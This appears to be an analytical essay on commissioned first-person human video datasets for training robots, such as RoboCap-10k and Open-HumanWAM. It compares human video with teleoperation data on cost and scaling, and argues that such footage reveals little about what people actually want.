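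Unscripted recordings go through similar checks. Annotators for RoboCap-10k removed idle time and walking between workplaces, and the finished collection contains only stretches in which both hands are doing an identifiable task. Half of its 1.4 million clips last less than 18 seconds. So although the hat camera recorded whole shifts, a learner gets few examples of workers stopping to rest, hesitating or going to help someone else.

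People who train models on these collections filter them again. For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues kept 7,082 of 11,194 hours from EgoSuite and 335 of 829 hours from EgoDex. They removed jerky movements and long periods of inactivity, and discarded any stretch in which the hands were active less than 70% of the time.

Privacy rules remove other evidence. RoboCap-10k has no sound, and software blurs the faces of customers and colleagues. Lightwheel also blurs faces. This is right for the people in the footage, who mostly did not ask to appear in it, but it removes the complaints, apologies and annoyed looks that a system needs in order to learn norms.

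The captions do not supply the missing information. Each RoboCap-10k clip comes with a description of the task, such as wiping a glass beaker with a paper towel. Hughes and colleagues describe some of these captions as expressing intent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, generated them from the video. The video showed the worker wiping the beaker but gave the model no way to determine whether the worker thought it needed wiping.

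### Whose work, and whose homes?

India and the Philippines account for about two thirds of RoboCap-10k's hours, and six of the 11 countries contribute less than 1% each. Household and personal activities are largely absent. Machine sewing and stitching make up 14.9% of the hours, compared with 3.4% for cooking.

Those shares reflect which businesses agreed to take part and which footage passed the checks. But a learner that treated them as choices in the Boltzmann model, with α at 1, would calculate that people value machine sewing 1.48 more than cooking, since ln(14.9 / 3.4) = 1.48.

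Paid recordings of housework can misrepresent what people want in ways that are easy to miss. A platform that pays by the hour will attract people who need the money and have the time. They may have smaller kitchens and older appliances than people who can afford a household robot, and different ideas about how tidy a kitchen should be. If buyers order thousands of hours of tidying, the footage will also make tidying look more important to people than it is.

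Buyers do want variety, but mainly in places and movements. Shawn Shen, who runs Memories.ai, told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens can provide useful variation. That variation helps a robot that has to work in both kitchens. To learn who wants coffee, the robot would also need to see mornings when people could have made coffee but didn't, and a recording of such a morning wouldn't fulfil an order for a video of someone making coffee.

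An experiment in *Open-HumanWAM* supports the buyers' interest in variety. It compared two series of collections, matched in length, that both grew to the same 5,000 hours from EgoSuite. One series started with few tasks and scenes, and the other with many. At 100 hours, the narrow collection covered 62 tasks and the varied one 2,288. Robot performance in unfamiliar scenes rose more steeply in the narrow series, where variety grew along with length. Because both series end with the same data, the steeper rise implies that the narrow collection started behind, by roughly 8 percentage points at 100 hours according to the fitted lines.

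### Human hours against robot hours

The usual alternative to filming people is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while it records its own movements. This gives the learner exact actions for a robot's body, but it is slow and expensive. Two studies by overlapping teams tested which kind of recording is more useful when the number of hours is the same.

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. For the human video, they estimated people's hand movements and converted them into gripper movements. They gave both copies the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks, then measured how accurately each copy predicted the movements in other robot recordings.

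On the 15 familiar tasks, human video and robot data led to similar errors (0.0067 and 0.0071). On 25 new tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human video than with robot data (0.0204 versus 0.0254). More human video kept improving the predictions for new tasks, while more robot data made no consistent difference.

In the 100-hour versions, however, the human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences and the robot data about 8,000, because robots move slowly and often sit idle. Robot data might do better in a comparison with equal numbers of sequences. But buyers pay by the hour, so hours are a reasonable basis for deciding what to collect.

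*HumanScale* also reports that a model trained on human video had success rates on a physical robot of 92.5% with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for a model without that training. The test did not include a model trained on robot data, so it shows that human video helps, but not that it works better than robot data on a physical robot.

*Open-HumanWAM* had simulated robots carry out tasks instead of just predicting movements. The human video in this comparison came from EgoSuite, so people had recorded it on purpose. After training on human or robot recordings, each model received 50 demonstrations of each of 50 two-armed tasks, all with the same plain background. The researchers then tested each model 50 times per task with new backgrounds and tabletop textures. In a harder test, they also changed the lighting and table height and added clutter.

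| Training before the robot demonstrations | New backgrounds and tabletops | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |

Each figure comes from 2,500 attempts, so a gap of 6.7 percentage points is too large to come from luck in the individual attempts. It could still partly reflect the particular robot recordings available. At 100 hours, robot data was slightly ahead in both tests, but by 500 hours human video had overtaken it.

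The third row may matter most to a buyer. According to 易's article, an hour of data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan, and an hour of teleoperation for 500 to 1,000. At those prices, 1,000 hours of human recordings would cost at most 300,000 yuan, while the 5,000 hours of robot data that did slightly worse would cost at least 2.5 million.

### Does the improvement continue?

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the amount of robot data fixed and increased the human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps. Success on four real-world tasks rose at every step. All the models trained for equally long because the smaller collections were repeated more often, so the benefit came from the additional footage.

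The largest test comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), a company with a product to sell. It trained a model called DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person human video, without any robot recordings at that stage, and announced that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, published in the newsletter topicqueue, gives the scores behind the announcement. After some further training on robot data, the average score over 14 tasks was 20% for the model trained on 1,000 hours of video, 28% for 10,000, 45% for 100,000 and 53% for a million.

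The average doesn't show how abruptly the robot improved at one task, turning a key in a lockbox. It scored 0% with every amount up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million. A buyer who had stopped at 100,000 hours would have had no reason to expect that jump, so "predictably" applies to the average and not to each skill. Dyna's announcement also mentions an increase from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but topicqueue points out that this was for a single manufacturing task. Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself, but the result is easier to believe because its direction agrees with the smaller studies.

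### Is commissioned video better than scraped video?

These results do not show that paying people to record videos works better than collecting the videos they upload. The human video in *HumanScale* came from the web and still did better than robot data.

*Open-HumanWAM* gives indirect evidence. In one experiment, a model trained on 1,000 hours of mixed video, a quarter of it from the internet, succeeded in 52.2% of attempts with new backgrounds, compared with 48.2% for a model trained on 1,000 hours from EgoSuite alone. The rest of the mixture differed too, so the web video may not explain the improvement, but it evidently did no great harm.

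The full collection has 50,000 hours of video, about 41,000 of them from the internet. Training an improved version of the model on all of it, rather than on 5,000 hours, raised success with new backgrounds from 62.4% to 73.2%. Most of the added footage must have been web video, so web video was still helping.

However, this was first-person web video, filtered for steady movement and visible hands. Neither study compared commissioned recordings with ordinary edited uploads. I expect commissioned video to have a larger advantage in tasks with long waits and awkward recoveries, because editors cut those parts.

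Commissioned recording has a clearer advantage in measurement. RoboCap-10k's hats have several cameras with known positions, so software can work out where the hands are in three dimensions. Models trained with this kind of information can perform much better. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained on 1,000 hours of video without hand-movement data succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with new backgrounds. Adding that data for half of the footage raised the success rate to 34.8%.

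### What a folded towel does not show

*Open-HumanWAM* reports that training on human video raised a physical robot's success at folding a towel from 50% to 80%, and from 10% to 60% when the tablecloth or lighting was different. Each condition had only ten attempts, but three other tasks also improved, so the robot had almost certainly become more skilful.

The researchers had settled every question about preferences before the test began. They chose the towel, decided that it should be folded and gave the robot 50 demonstrations of folding. A robot could get full marks with no information about whether the owner keeps towels folded in a cupboard or hangs them on a hook, or whether this one is still damp.

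Recording more videos that a buyer ordered would not help a learner infer whether the people in them like folded towels. Suppose that people who like folded towels fold them after 90% of washes, and people who don't care fold them after 20%. If a learner starts with a 50% probability that a person likes folded towels and then sees that person fold one unprompted, the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If a buyer ordered the video, both kinds of people fold the towel every time, so the probability stays at 50% however many videos the learner sees.

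Greater skill can't make up for this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of households want their towels folded. A properly folded towel is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and having a robot take over the table for ten minutes has a disutility of 0.5 for everybody. A robot that folds towels in every home has an average value of

0.3 × (success rate) − 0.5

This is −0.35 at a success rate of 50% and −0.26 at 80%. Even a robot that never fails would do more harm than good, at −0.20. A robot with an 80% success rate that folded only for the households that wanted it would be worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to each of them.

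Commissioned recording could help identify those households, because the people in the footage can answer questions. A company that already pays someone to wear a camera could pay them to spend an evening as they like, keep the pauses and abandoned tasks in the footage, and ask the next day which chores they would happily have skipped. The answers might be inaccurate or merely polite, and the footage would contain long stretches without useful hand activity, which buyers currently refuse to pay for.
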